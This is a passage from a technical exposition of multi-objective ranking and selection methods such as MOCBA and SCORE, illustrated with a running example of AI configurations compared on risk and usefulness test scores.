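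The next table shows these measures for five possible mistakes. The reference point for hypervolume is a risk of 1 and a usefulness of 0. Opportunity costs are sums over the misclassified configurations, without the rescaling and averaging in the original method.

| Estimated set | Mistake | Number wrong | Jaccard | Lost hypervolume | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | D included | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.06 |
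| A, B, C, E, F | F included | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.26 |
| A, B, E | C excluded | 1 | 0.75 | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| A, B, C | E excluded | 1 | 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.08 |
| A, B, D, E | D replaces C | 2 | 0.60 | 0.007 | 0.12 |

Counting and Jaccard penalize including D and including F equally, although F is much further from the frontier. Opportunity cost is more than four times as large for F as for D. Hypervolume penalizes neither, because adding a dominated configuration to a complete Pareto set doesn't change the area.

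In the last row, replacing C with D is the worst mistake in the table by count and by Jaccard, but it loses less hypervolume than dropping C alone because D covers much of the area that C covered. An evaluator who needs some good option in that region would prefer {A, B, D, E} to {A, B, E}, while one who wants an accurate list would prefer {A, B, E}.

Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. In the table, dropping E reduces hypervolume five times as much as dropping C, because E's advantage in usefulness extends over every risk level from 0.25 to 1. With a reference point at a risk of 0.30 and a usefulness of 0.40, dropping E would reduce hypervolume by 0.004, and dropping C would still reduce it by 0.012.

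The choice of measure affects how runs should be divided among configurations. Hunter and colleagues explain that procedures aimed at misclassification tend to use many runs to separate configurations near the frontier. A procedure aimed at hypervolume may use more runs to measure configurations that clearly belong to the Pareto set. In the example, a procedure aimed at misclassification would concentrate on C and D, even though a mistake between them reduces the area only slightly.

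Ondes and Hunter calculate one distance for false exclusion and another for false inclusion, and use the larger as their measure of error. The measure is for problems with a continuous range of designs, where finding exactly the right set is unrealistic.

### Differences too small to matter

Bechhofer's δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, defines an indifference zone. With one measure this is simple, because any candidate within δ of the best is an acceptable choice. In *Bi-objective Ranking and Selection Using Stochastic Kriging*, Rojas Gonzalez, Branke and Van Nieuwenhuyse (2022) found only a few procedures that extend the idea to several measures.

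The evaluator could use the zone only to excuse mistakes. With a zone of 0.05 on each test, the evaluator could excuse including D, which would belong to the Pareto set if its risk were slightly more than 0.02 lower. Including F would still count as an error, because F would remain dominated even if it improved by 0.05 on both tests.

Building the zone into the definition of dominance can make the evaluator discard the safest configurations. Suppose the evaluator treats risks within 0.05 of each other as equal. B then dominates A, because it is much more useful and their risks differ by only 0.04. C dominates B for the same reason. The evaluator would discard both A and B and be left with nothing as safe as either, even though C doesn't dominate A, since their risks differ by 0.08. A fixed zone also works badly for low risk rates, because it treats A and B as equally risky when B's risk is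 three times A's. A zone based on the ratio of the risks would avoid only the second problem.

### Ties and near-ties

Smaller gaps take more runs to detect. Reducing the chance that C fails to dominate D to 5% takes about 1,500 runs of each test on each of C and D, and would take about 150,000 if both gaps were a tenth as wide. Saerens and colleagues express a problem's difficulty as a sum of terms 1/Δ², where Δ is a candidate's gap, so the difficulty grows without limit as the gaps shrink.

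With an exact tie in risk, even an unlimited number of runs may not eliminate false inclusions. If D's true risk were 0.10, the same as C's, and its usefulness still 0.66, C would dominate D because it would be equally safe and more useful. More runs would settle the usefulness comparison, but the observed risks would still differ by chance. D would look safer in about half of all evaluations, so the probability of a false inclusion would approach one half.

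Switching to strict dominance, the rule that Xue and colleagues use, doesn't help. C no longer dominates D under that rule, so D belongs in the set. But C will still look better than D on both tests in about half of evaluations, and each of those results now counts as a false exclusion.

Theorists usually assume that the problem doesn't arise. Applegate and colleagues require every Pareto configuration to differ from every other candidate on each measure by more than a fixed amount. Zhao and colleagues assume only that no two candidates have identical rates on all measures, which still allows a tie on one of them. The distance that Ondes and Hunter propose handles such ties better, because it adds no penalty for including a point that no other point strictly dominates.

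Two AI configurations can easily have exactly the same true usefulness. This happens, for example, when a developer adds a filter that never fires on the usefulness test. The filtered version dominates if it is any safer, but the unfiltered version will look more useful about half the time. The evaluator can avoid being misled by checking whether the filter fired, which the average scores don't show.

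Observed scores can also tie when the true rates differ, because 200 runs can produce only 201 different scores. C and D record the same number of risk successes in about 5% of evaluations. The probability that C fails to dominate D is 0.38 if the evaluator lets C dominate despite a tie on one test, and 0.44 if C must have a strict advantage on both. The normal approximation, which ignores ties, gives 0.41.

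### Which error is worse when one measure is a risk

The general methods treat all measures alike. Lee and colleagues, for example, calculate opportunity cost by rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates and then adding them. In the running example both tests span 0.28, so a point of risk counts as much as a point of usefulness. If the developer withdrew F, the range of risk would shrink to 0.23 and each point of risk would count for more, even though nobody's view of the danger had changed.

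False inclusion can put people in danger for no benefit. A developer who picks F from the estimated set accepts a risk of 0.30, when E would have been safer and more useful. The scores would also make F look better than it is. F usually enters the set because it scores as safer than E and more useful than C. In the evaluations where that happens, its measured risk averages about 0.26 and its measured usefulness about 0.69, while its true rates are 0.30 and 0.64. The harm may fall on people outside the company, who have no say in the choice.

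False exclusion can be just as dangerous if the lost configuration is a safe one. When C appears to dominate B, a developer who wanted B's low risk may choose C, believing it is safer. The deployed system's true risk is then 0.10 instead of 0.06. A false exclusion is also harder to correct. Evaluators tend to examine the configurations they keep more closely, which may expose a false inclusion, but they have little reason to retest those they have discarded.

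Losing E, on the other hand, reduces the usefulness available and removes the riskiest member of the set. Including D is also a mild error, because a developer who chose it over C would accept 0.02 more risk and 0.04 less usefulness. The harm depends on which configuration the evaluator misjudges and what the developer deploys as a result, so the number of errors of either kind is a poor measure of it.

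Which error is more serious also depends on the stage of testing. In a first screening, wrongly excluding a low-risk configuration is the more serious error, and the evaluator can keep doubtful candidates such as D because more tests will follow. If the developer will choose directly from the estimated set, a false inclusion far from the frontier becomes more serious, because no later test will correct it.

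### Why the observed frontier looks too good

The observed frontier is the set of scores of the configurations that appear undominated. It tends to look better than the true frontier, even when each score is unbiased, because a configuration is more likely to appear undominated when the errors in its scores are favorable.

Six identical copies of C, each with a true risk of 0.10 and a true usefulness of 0.70, have a true frontier of a single point. If an evaluator runs each test 200 times on each copy, the lowest observed risk will average about 0.073 and the highest observed usefulness about 0.741. The errors on the two tests are unrelated, so the formula for unrelated measures applies, and an average of about 2.45 copies will look undominated. The evaluator would seem to have a choice between a safer system and a more useful one, even though all six are the same.

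In the running example, the bias is largest for configurations that are included by chance. Across the evaluations in which C fails to dominate D, D's observed risk averages 0.109, compared with a true rate of 0.12, and its observed usefulness averages 0.672 rather than 0.66. C's scores are biased the other way in those evaluations, with observed usefulness averaging 0.689 and observed risk averaging 0.109, the same as D's.

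Adding candidates makes the problem worse because it creates more chances for a lucky score. With 108 copies of C instead of six, the lowest observed risk would average about 0.05, half the true rate.

For this reason, Hunter and colleagues judge a procedure by the true values of the configurations it selects, which researchers can calculate on test problems where they know the right answer. An evaluator of real systems can approximate this by rerunning the selected configurations on new items and reporting only the new scores. Those scores are free of the selection effect as long as the evaluator doesn't use them to select again.

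## Multi-objective optimal computing budget allocation

For problems with a single measure, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) uses a simple rule that Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues published in 2000. Every candidate except the apparent best gets runs in proportion to σ²/δ², where σ² is the variance of its observations and δ is the gap between its average and the best one. The apparent best is compared with every other candidate, so its number of runs depends on all of theirs. It gets σ_b √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²) runs, where σ_b is its standard deviation, and Nᵢ and σᵢ² are the number of runs and the variance for each other candidate i. If usefulness were the only measure in the running example, E would be best and would get 33% of the runs. C, 0.08 behind, would get 30%, and A, 0.28 behind, would get 3%.

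With two measures, there is no single best candidate to measure the gaps from. D's status depends mainly on C, F's depends on several other configurations, and A's depends on whether any other configuration is as safe. Lee and colleagues adapted OCBA to this situation in 2004 and called the result MOCBA. MOCBA assumes that each simulation run measures every objective. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent is running each test once on the same configuration.

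### The 2004 index

The 2004 version gives each configuration i an index, which adds up the probabilities that each rival dominates it:

ψᵢ = Σ(j ≠ i) P(j dominates i)

A configuration with an index near zero probably belongs to the Pareto set. The probabilities are Bayesian: they describe what the evaluator should believe about the true rates after seeing the scores. Suppose that before testing, the evaluator's belief about a rate is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v². After n runs with average x̄ and known variance σ² per run, the updated belief is also normal, with

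mean = (σ²m + nv²x̄) / (σ² + nv²)

variance = σ²v² / (σ² + nv²)

If an evaluator knows almost nothing beforehand, v² is very large. The belief then has a mean close to the observed score x̄ and a variance close to σ²/n, the square of the usual standard error. In practice σ² is unknown, so the procedure uses the variance of the observations instead.

The probability that j dominates i is the probability that j's true risk is lower than i's, times the probability that its true usefulness is higher. Each factor is Φ(observed gap ÷ SE of the gap), which is the formula from the previous section with observed rates in place of true ones.

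Suppose that after 200 runs of each test, the observed rates equal the true ones. The probability that B dominates C is 0.042 and the probability that D does is 0.051. The other three rivals add almost nothing, so C's index is about 0.09. D's index is about 0.79, mostly because C dominates it with probability 0.594 and B with probability 0.199. F's index is 2.77. The index can exceed 1 because it is a sum, and it does so when several rivals probably dominate the same configuration.

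Multiplying the two factors assumes that the errors on the two measures are independent. This is reasonable here because the risk and usefulness tests use separate items. It can fail if the evaluator grades the same run for both, for example by checking whether an agent finished a task and whether it did anything unsafe. If the two results had a correlation of 0.5 within each run, the probability that C dominates D would be 0.56 instead of 0.59. The effect on a whole procedure can also be small. When Applegate and colleagues tested several procedures on a problem with 25 designs, correlations of −0.4 and 0.8 between the measures made little difference to the rate of misclassification.

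### Choosing the next runs

The 2004 procedure requires the user to know K, the number of configurations in the Pareto set. It then works as follows:

1. Run every configuration the same small number of times.
2. Calculate all the indices and put the K configurations with the lowest ones into the estimated set.
3. Stop if the highest index in the set is below a chosen limit, or if the budget has run out.
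4. For each configuration, inside or outside the set, calculate how far the summed index of the set's members would fall if that configuration received a few more runs.
5. Give the next runs to the configuration with the largest fall, or divide them among the top few in proportion to their falls. Return to step 2.

Step 4 is a forecast. It assumes that the new runs leave every average where it is and only shrink the standard errors, which is why each batch has to be small. In the example, with K = 4 and a batch of 20 more runs of each test, the figures are:

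| Configuration | Index | Fall in the summed index of A, B, C and E if this configuration gets the batch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| D | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| F | 2.77 | less than 0.001 |

C gets the next runs because it has the highest index in the set and is the strongest threat to B and E, so measuring it better reduces all three indices. D is the configuration that an evaluator is most likely to misclassify, but it comes only third because it is outside the set and its own index doesn't count.

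Leaving D's index out is harmless if the true K is 4, since D can enter a set of four only by pushing out a true member. But an evaluator doesn't know K. Setting K to 3 would make the procedure drop C. Setting it to 5 would add D, and more testing would bring D's index closer to 1 as it became clearer that C dominates D. The highest index in the set would then never stay below the limit, and the procedure would run until the budget was gone.

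### What the 2004 experiments showed

In the five-design experiment described earlier, two designs formed the Pareto set, and Lee and colleagues judged each division of runs by the higher of those two designs' indices. The best division of 400 runs, found with the true means, lowered this figure to 0.00056 and did as well as 550 runs divided equally. It gave 62% of the runs to the two Pareto designs and another 20% to a design that was slightly worse than one of them on every measure.

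In 20 trials, the sequential procedure stopped after an average of 297 runs, even though it had to estimate the means as it went. It divided the runs roughly as the optimal allocation did. Lee and colleagues suggest that it needed fewer runs than the "optimal" 400 because it could use the results of earlier steps.

Lucky observations may also have made the procedure stop early, because it stops as soon as its own estimate of the index is low enough. The 20 trials took between 39 and 638 runs. The shortest ran each Pareto design 12 times and every other design five times. If that trial had the same true means as the optimal allocation, the index based on those means would have been about 0.17 for one of the Pareto designs, roughly 300 times the limit. The published results include the number of runs but not how often the procedure chose the right set, so the figure of 297 runs is weak evidence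 of efficiency.

### Dropping the known number of Pareto members

By 2005 the group had a version that does not need K, which Lee and colleagues published in full in 2010. It replaces the sum with a product:

qᵢ = Π(j ≠ i) [1 − P(j dominates i)]

This approximates the probability that no rival dominates i, so a Pareto configuration should have a value near 1 and a dominated one a value near 0. As Lee and colleagues describe it in their 2006 paper, the procedure can simply select every configuration with q of at least 0.5. It then limits the two errors:

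P(false exclusion) ≤ Σ(i left out) qᵢ

P(false inclusion) ≤ Σ(i selected) (1 − qᵢ)

The 0.5 cutoff minimizes the total of the two sums. Moving a configuration into the set removes q from one sum and adds 1 − q to the other, which lowers the total only if q is above 0.5.

In the example, the values are 0.980 for A, 0.914 for B, 0.909 for C, 0.325 for D, 0.963 for E and 0.003 for F. The procedure selects A, B, C and E. The sum for false exclusion is 0.325 + 0.003, or about 0.33, and the sum for false inclusion is about 0.23.

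The previous section treated D as a possible false inclusion because the true rates were fixed and the scores varied, so D could wrongly look undominated. Here the scores are fixed and exclude D from the set, so the possible error is a false exclusion, in which D actually belongs in the set.

The limit on false exclusion is approximate and doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because the product treats comparisons with different rivals as independent. The actual probability that no rival dominates D is about 0.35, which exceeds the calculated limit of 0.33 for D and F together.

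The 0.5 cutoff also works badly for groups of near-identical configurations, which are common when a developer makes small changes to one model. If six copies of C have equal observed scores, each has a 0.25 probability of dominating any other, so q is 0.75⁵, or 0.24, for all six. The procedure would leave out all six, although at least one must belong to the Pareto set. Keeping the configurations whose observed scores are undominated would avoid this.

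### From the error bounds to an allocation

The allocation rules come from using a Lagrangian, a standard method for constrained optimization, to minimize one of the two error bounds for a fixed total number of runs. At the best allocation, an extra run reduces the bound by the same amount whichever configuration receives it. Otherwise, the evaluator could lower the bound further by moving runs from one configuration to another.

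To make the calculation manageable, the procedure reduces each configuration i outside the set to a single comparison. It finds the rival j that is most likely to dominate i, and then the measure on which j's advantage is least certain. How clear that comparison is depends on

δ² / (σᵢ²/Nᵢ + σⱼ²/Nⱼ)

where δ is the observed gap on that measure and N is the number of runs. The probability of getting the comparison wrong falls roughly exponentially as this ratio rises. With a very large budget, the least clear comparison accounts for almost all of the error, so the best allocation makes all the ratios equal. That gives

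Nᵢ ∝ (σᵢ² + σⱼ²/ρ) / δ²

where ρ is Nⱼ/Nᵢ, which the procedure takes from the previous round. This is the OCBA rule with the rival's noise added.

A configuration d that acts as the rival for several others needs enough runs to serve all those comparisons. Balancing the value of a run on d against the value of a run on each of the others gives

N_d = σ_d √( Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ² )

The sum covers the configurations for which d is the chosen rival, and this is the OCBA formula for the best candidate.

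In the example, C is the chosen rival for both D and F. D's comparison is on risk, where the gap is 0.02, and F's is on usefulness, where the gap is 0.06. With equal runs so far, ρ is 1 and the calculation is:

| Configuration | Role | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | dominated by C | (0.1056 + 0.09) / 0.02² = 489 | 45% |
| F | dominated by C | (0.2304 + 0.21) / 0.06² = 122 | 11% |
| C | dominates D and F | √(0.852 × 489² + 0.911 × 122²) = 466 | 43% |
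| A, B, E | chosen rival of neither | 0 | 0% |

These are shares of the total budget, including runs already made. F has had 200 pairs of runs, more than its share, so it gets no more for now. In *Application of Multi-Objective Simulation-Optimization Techniques to Inventory Management Problems* (Lee, Teng and colleagues, 2005), each round adds 10 runs to the budget and gives no configuration more than five. With those settings, the next round would give five pairs each to C and D. The 2004 procedure would have given the whole batch to C.

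If the observed rates stayed equal to the true ones, the next 1,200 pairs would all go to C and D, bringing each to 800 and leaving the others at 200. The expected number of misclassified configurations would then be about 0.21, compared with about 0.31 if the 1,200 pairs were spread equally.

### Only the larger error counts

A, B and E get nothing in that table because the allocation tries to reduce only the false-exclusion bound. The procedure in the 2005 and 2006 papers keeps this bound at least as large as the false-inclusion bound. If it comes out smaller, the procedure drops the least certain members of the estimated set until the false-inclusion bound is no longer the larger one. This step may drop a safe configuration.

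According to Branke and Zhang (2015), in *A New Myopic Sequential Sampling Algorithm for Multi-Objective Problems*, the 2010 procedure estimates both errors in each round and applies a rule that reduces the higher one. The 2007 variant by Lee and colleagues, which minimises expected opportunity cost instead of the probability of error, has a separate rule for each case.

A member of the set may be at risk of being dominated and also be the main threat to another member. For example, C is the main threat to B, and B is the main threat to A. The rule for errors inside the set bases B's allocation on whichever of these two comparisons is less clear. If B is harder to separate from C, which might dominate it, B gets runs according to variance over squared gap, like a dominated configuration. If B is harder to separate from A, which it might dominate, B gets runs by the square-root formula, like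 a dominating one. In this example B is harder to separate from C, so the first case applies.

Sorting the example this way, with probabilities of dominance instead of opportunity costs, puts all four members in the dominated role. D takes the dominating role because it is the most likely to dominate C. The budget shares are then 37% for D, 36% for C, 12% for B, 8% for E, 6% for A and none for F.

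The choice between the two rules matters little for C and D, the hardest pair, because both rules favour them. It matters more for A, B and E, which contribute 0.14 to the false-inclusion bound but get no runs while the false-exclusion bound is larger. Applegate and colleagues object that using only one of the two errors as the criterion is a heuristic. Guy Feldman and Susan Hunter had already worked out the best allocation for both errors together when there are exactly two measures, and Applegate and colleagues did so for three or more. The next section covers these solutions.

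### Later tests

The 2005 paper applied MOCBA to two inventory problems, each with 25 candidate policies. In one, a supplier serves two classes of customer and wants low costs and few delayed orders. MOCBA needed 1,262 simulation runs to bring both error bounds below 0.05, and equal allocation needed 3,450. In the other, an airline chooses where in its network to keep spare parts. MOCBA needed 1,048 runs to bring the bounds below 0.1, compared with 6,750 for equal allocation. The two methods selected the same set of policies in each problem. However, nobody knew the true Pareto sets, and both methods used MOCBA's error estimates to determine when to stop.

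The 2007 test is more convincing because Lee and colleagues knew the right answer and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. They used 25 designs with three measures, five of them in the Pareto set, and ran the opportunity-cost variant. These are the runs that each method needed to find the exact set with a given probability:

| Probability of the exact set | Opportunity-cost variant | Equal allocation | Ratio |
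|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 590 | 2,400 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 750 | 3,650 | 4.9 |
| 99% | 1,400 | 6,860 | 4.9 |

The saving is large partly because many of the 25 designs are far from the frontier, so equal allocation wastes most of its runs. An evaluator whose candidates are mostly close variants of one model should expect a smaller saving.

Independent researchers have confirmed that MOCBA outperforms equal allocation, but not that it is the best adaptive method. Branke and Zhang compared it with their own procedure, covered in a later section, on a problem with 16 designs and two measures. They had to read MOCBA's results from a published graph, and found MOCBA slightly ahead at larger budgets. *Efficient Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Zhang, 2018) repeated the test with working MOCBA code. MOCBA was still much better than equal allocation but worse than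 Branke and Zhang's procedure, with the largest difference at about 1,600 runs. The later comparison is more reliable because both methods ran under identical settings.

Applegate and colleagues also retested MOCBA on the 25-design problem from the 2010 paper. It had a slightly higher rate of misclassification than their own methods and than a revision of MOCBA based on large-deviations theory, a branch of probability introduced in the next section. They also found that MOCBA's division of runs started well but became worse than equal allocation at very large budgets. They believe this happened because both error estimates became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, after which the program always applied the same rule. By then the real probability of error was close to zero, so the flaw did little harm.

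Applegate and colleagues calculated the allocation for 250 candidates with three measures in a median time of about one second on an ordinary computer, far less time than most AI tests take.

MOCBA can also help when there are too many candidates to test each one. In the 2006 paper, Lee and colleagues built it into an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. The algorithm used q as each candidate's fitness. It applied loose error limits during the search, when a rough ranking was enough, and strict ones for the final selection. A developer could search combinations of prompts and filter settings in the same way.

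### Reliance on early estimates

The allocation rules are optimal only in the limit of an infinite budget, and they require the true means and variances. MOCBA uses estimates instead, and the earliest ones may rest on five or ten runs. If a configuration does badly in those runs by chance, its estimated gap to its rivals will be large. Since the rule divides by the squared gap, that configuration will get few further runs, and the error may go uncorrected. Limiting how many runs a configuration can receive in one round keeps the whole budget from shifting suddenly, but it doesn't guarantee that an unlucky configuration gets more runs.

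Low risk rates make this worse, because a configuration with no successes on the risk test has an estimated variance of zero. With 10 runs, D has a 28% chance of recording no successes. In about 10% of evaluations, neither C nor D would record a success, and the formula for their risk comparison would divide zero by zero.

A larger first stage would help, though it would divide more of the budget equally. Replacing the prior that assumes almost no knowledge with one that gives some weight to nonzero risk would also help. A later section covers Zhao and colleagues' version of MOCBA for success-or-failure results.

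### The indifference-zone variant

Close pairs such as C and D take most of the runs even when the evaluator doesn't care about the difference between them. Teng, Lee and Chew (2010), in *Integration of indifference-zone with multi-objective computing budget allocation*, address this by adding an indifference zone to MOCBA, so that candidates within a set tolerance on a measure count as equal on it. They changed the probability of being undominated, the definition of the Pareto set and the allocation rules to match, and report that this saves a significant part of the budget when candidates perform almost alike.

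Zhang points out that the zone has a sharp boundary. Candidates just inside and just outside it get different verdicts, so the procedure may use many runs to determine which side a candidate is on.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example tolerates differences of 0.03 in risk and 0.05 in usefulness. C and D then count as equal on both measures, so the procedure no longer needs to separate them. But B now counts as equal to D in usefulness, because they differ by only 0.04, and B is safer by 0.06, so B dominates D. This result holds only if the usefulness gap between B and D is below 0.05, and the true gap is just 0.01 below that threshold. For that margin to equal two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 18,400 usefulness runs on each of B and D, compared with about 2,000 risk runs on each of C and D without the indifference zone.

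Zhang addresses this by accepting some mistakes near the boundary between dominated and undominated. The method adds borderline categories between clearly dominated and clearly undominated, and counts a candidate as correctly classified if it lands in the right category or an adjacent one. With the tolerances above, D is borderline dominated, because C is better on both measures but by less than the tolerance. Classifying D as borderline undominated would count as correct, and only classifying it as clearly undominated would be an error.

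## Allocations that make the error probability fall fastest

MOCBA uses bounds on the two errors and, in each round, allocates samples to reduce only the larger one. Other methods work directly with the probability of misclassification and look for the budget shares that make it fall fastest as the budget grows. With two measures, this calculation is exact and accounts for both errors together.

### Decay rates

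Large-deviations theory studies how likely an average is to land far from its true value. Unless the observations have heavy tails, that probability falls exponentially with the number of runs. If each configuration keeps a fixed share of the budget, the probability of misclassification does too. The decay rate z is the exponent:

z = −lim (1/n) log P(misclassification)

where n is the total budget and the limit lets n grow forever. The probability then shrinks roughly like e^(−zn). With z = 0.0004, about 1,700 extra runs halve it. With z = 0.0008, about 870 do.

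As with MOCBA, suppose that one unit of budget buys a pair of runs, one on each test, for the same configuration, and that their errors are independent. Write α for a configuration's share of the budget. The probability that D looks safer than C then has the decay rate

δ² / ( 2(σ_C²/α_C + σ_D²/α_D) )

where δ is the risk gap of 0.02 and σ² is the variance of one risk run. Multiplied by n, this is half the square of the gap measured in standard errors. With equal shares of one sixth, it is 0.0004 / (2 × 6 × 0.1956), or 0.00017.

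If a mistake requires two independent comparisons to go wrong, their rates add. If any one of several mistakes is enough, only the smallest rate matters. At n = 10,000, a mistake with rate 0.0004 has a probability of about e^(−4), or 0.018, and one with rate 0.001 has about e^(−10), or 0.00005. The best allocation therefore solves this problem:

maximize z, subject to: the rate of every possible mistake is at least z, and the shares add up to 1.

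In 2004, Peter Glynn and Sandeep Juneja derived the allocation that makes the error probability fall fastest when choosing a single best candidate. When the observations are normal and the best candidate's share of the runs is much larger than the others', their allocation reduces to the OCBA rule. A configuration with a share of zero would make z zero, so the solution gives every configuration some runs.

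False exclusions are easy to account for. With Feldman's simplification, we only need to check cases where one Pareto configuration appears to dominate another, which gives 12 ordered pairs in the example. False inclusion is harder to account for because D enters the estimated set only if no rival appears to dominate it, and the comparisons with those rivals are dependent because they all use D's scores.

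### Phantom Pareto systems

Hunter and McClosky solved this difficulty for two independent measures in a 2016 paper on plant breeding, using invented points called phantom Pareto systems. *SCORE Allocations for Bi-objective Ranking and Selection* (Feldman and Hunter, 2018) extended the method to correlated measures.

The Pareto configurations, from safest to riskiest, are A, B, C and E. Each phantom combines the usefulness of one configuration with the risk of the next. B and C, for example, produce a phantom with a risk of 0.10 and a usefulness of 0.62. Any configuration that beats this phantom on both measures is more useful than A and B and safer than C and E, so none of the four can dominate it. Two more phantoms cover the ends of the list, because the four also can't dominate a configuration that is safer than A or more useful than E.

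A dominated configuration is therefore falsely included when it appears to dominate at least one of the five phantoms. This condition replaces the requirement that every rival fails to dominate it, and the probability of false inclusion falls at the smallest of the five phantoms' rates. The phantoms also move with the observed scores of the configurations that define them, but this causes no trouble with two measures. If noise reverses the order of two Pareto configurations on only one measure, one of them appears to dominate the other, which the calculation already counts as a false exclusion.

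To compare D and F, treat the phantoms as fixed for now. The score of a dominated configuration is the smallest value, over all the phantoms, of

Σ gap² / (2σ²)

The sum covers only the measures on which the configuration is worse than the phantom. D's variances are 0.1056 for risk and 0.2244 for usefulness, and F's are 0.21 and 0.2304.

| Phantom | Risk | Usefulness | Value for D | Value for F |
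|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 (from A) | no requirement | 0.0473 | 0.1867 |
| 2 | 0.06 (from B) | 0.50 (from A) | 0.0170 | 0.1371 |
| 3 | 0.10 (from C) | 0.62 (from B) | 0.0019 | 0.0952 |
| 4 | 0.25 (from E) | 0.70 (from C) | 0.0036 | 0.0138 |
| 5 | no requirement | 0.78 (from E) | 0.0321 | 0.0425 |

D is already more useful than phantom 3, so it only has to look 0.02 safer than it is to be wrongly included in the Pareto set. Its score is 0.02² / (2 × 0.1056) = 0.00189. F is most likely to be wrongly included by beating phantom 4, which requires it to look 0.05 safer and 0.06 more useful than it is. Its score is 0.05² / (2 × 0.21) + 0.06² / (2 × 0.2304) = 0.01376.

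Feldman and Hunter's SCORE rule gives each dominated configuration runs in inverse proportion to its score, so D gets about 7.3 times as many runs as F (0.01376 / 0.00189).

### Correlation within a run

The calculation changes if the evaluator grades the same run for both risk and usefulness. Let a and b be the gaps on the two measures, each divided by its standard deviation, and let ρ be the correlation between doing well on one measure and doing well on the other. If the configuration has to make up ground on both, the value for a phantom is usually

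(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (2(1 − ρ²))

For F and phantom 4, a is 0.109 and b is 0.125. If F's safe runs also tend to be its useful ones, with ρ = 0.4, good luck on one measure tends to come with good luck on the other. F's score drops to 0.0099, and D gets only 5.2 times as many runs as F. If F tends to finish tasks by doing something unsafe, with ρ = −0.4, F's score rises to 0.0229 and the ratio rises to 12. D's score stays the same because it depends on luck on only one measure.

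Feldman and Hunter tested how ignoring correlation affects the decay rate, using ten random problems with correlations from −0.81 to 0.80. Treating the measures as independent lowered the average rate by 19% with 20 designs, 9% with 100 and 15% with 1,000. An evaluator who already has both grades for each run can estimate the correlation ρ without collecting more data.

### The best shares for the example

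The full problem also takes account of the noise in the Pareto configurations' scores. With the true rates and no correlation, its solution is:

| Configuration | Share | Mistake that limits the rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9% | B looks safer than A |
| B | 4.9% | B looks safer than A |
| C | 40.8% | D looks safer than C |
| D | 44.2% | D looks safer than C |
| E | 2.5% | C looks more useful than E |
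| F | 4.7% | F looks safer than E and more useful than C |

The decay rate is 0.00044, compared with 0.00017 for equal shares. Equal shares would therefore need about 2.6 times the budget to reach the same very small probability of error.

MOCBA's two rules also favor C and D, but one gave no runs to A, B and E, and the other gave none to F. Here D gets 9.4 times as many runs as F. The scores imply a ratio of only 7.3 because they treat the Pareto configurations' rates as known. But noise in C's score nearly doubles the runs D needs, while noise in the scores of C and E increases the runs F needs by only about half.

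### When most candidates are dominated

The scores become accurate as the number of dominated configurations grows. Feldman and Hunter keep the Pareto set fixed and add dominated configurations spread fairly evenly behind the frontier, but not arbitrarily close to it. With r configurations in total, each dominated configuration gets a share of order 1/r and each Pareto configuration a share of order 1/√r.

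The square root comes from the OCBA formula for the best candidate. If m similar rivals get N runs each, the formula gives the best candidate about √(mN²), or √m × N, runs. With 100 rivals, that is ten times as many runs as each rival gets, and with 10,000, a hundred times as many.

The Pareto configurations are measured so precisely that they rarely appear to dominate one another, so in the limit only false inclusion determines the allocation.

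The procedure still guards against losing a safe configuration, which may be an evaluator's main concern. False exclusions become rare precisely because the Pareto configurations get so many runs. Feldman and Hunter also count a dominated configuration that looks undominated as a false inclusion even when it makes a Pareto configuration look dominated, so the allocation guards against that kind of loss too.

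However, the theory does not account for how much worse one error is than the other. If the evaluator considers a false exclusion 100 times as bad, the expected harm is 100 × e^(−zn), which decays at the same rate as e^(−zn). For the same reason, Hunter and McClosky found that minimizing the expected number of misclassified configurations gives the same limiting shares as minimizing the probability of any misclassification, at least for independent measures.

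An evaluator can instead require the probability of false exclusion to fall faster than that of false inclusion. In the running example, making it fall twice as fast would take about 10% more runs, mostly on A, B and E, without slowing the fall in the probability of false inclusion. The increase is small because C and D already take most of the runs.

Problems can also be far from this limit. In one of Feldman and Hunter's test problems, only 9 of 100 designs were in the Pareto set, yet about 74% of the weight in the optimal solution was on constraints against false exclusion. The practical version of SCORE keeps all those constraints. It uses the scores to divide runs among the dominated designs and, for each phantom, keeps only the one or two dominated designs closest to it. This makes the problem much smaller. For 1,000 designs, the exact solution took 18 minutes to calculate, while SCORE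 took 0.13 seconds.

### Three or more measures

If an evaluator adds a third measure, such as cost, a dominated configuration must beat each Pareto configuration on at least one of the three to enter the estimated set. With p Pareto configurations and d measures, there are dᵖ ways to do this, each with its own rate. For 30 configurations with 10 in the Pareto set, that makes 20 × 3¹⁰, or 1,180,980 rates, not counting those for false exclusions. With two measures, there are only 20 × 11, or 220, because 10 Pareto configurations define 11 phantoms.

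Phantoms exist with three measures too, but they no longer give the exact rate. Applegate and colleagues show why with a small example in which lower values are better. The Pareto designs are (2, 2.5, 5) and (5, 3, 2), and the dominated design is (6, 5.3, 8). All variances are 1, and the designs get equal shares of the samples. To beat one of the phantoms, a design needs only a value below 2.5 on the second measure, where 2.5 is the better of the two Pareto values. The dominated design is most likely to beat the first Pareto design on that measure if their sample averages meet halfway, at 3.9. But the second Pareto design has a value of 3 on that measure, so it would still dominate. The phantom calculation leaves this out and gives a decay rate of 0.653, when the true rate is 0.737.

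If there are two measures and the first design's estimate moves past the second's on one of them, the first design would appear dominated and the calculation would count a false exclusion. There may be no false exclusion with three measures, because the first design can still be better on another one.

The error shrinks when the Pareto designs get many runs, because they are then unlikely to change places. Applegate and colleagues use the phantoms as an approximation in the MO-SCORE method, which divides runs among the dominated designs by their scores and keeps only the constraints for the closest competitors of each phantom and each Pareto design. A faster version, iMO-SCORE, also treats the measures as independent.

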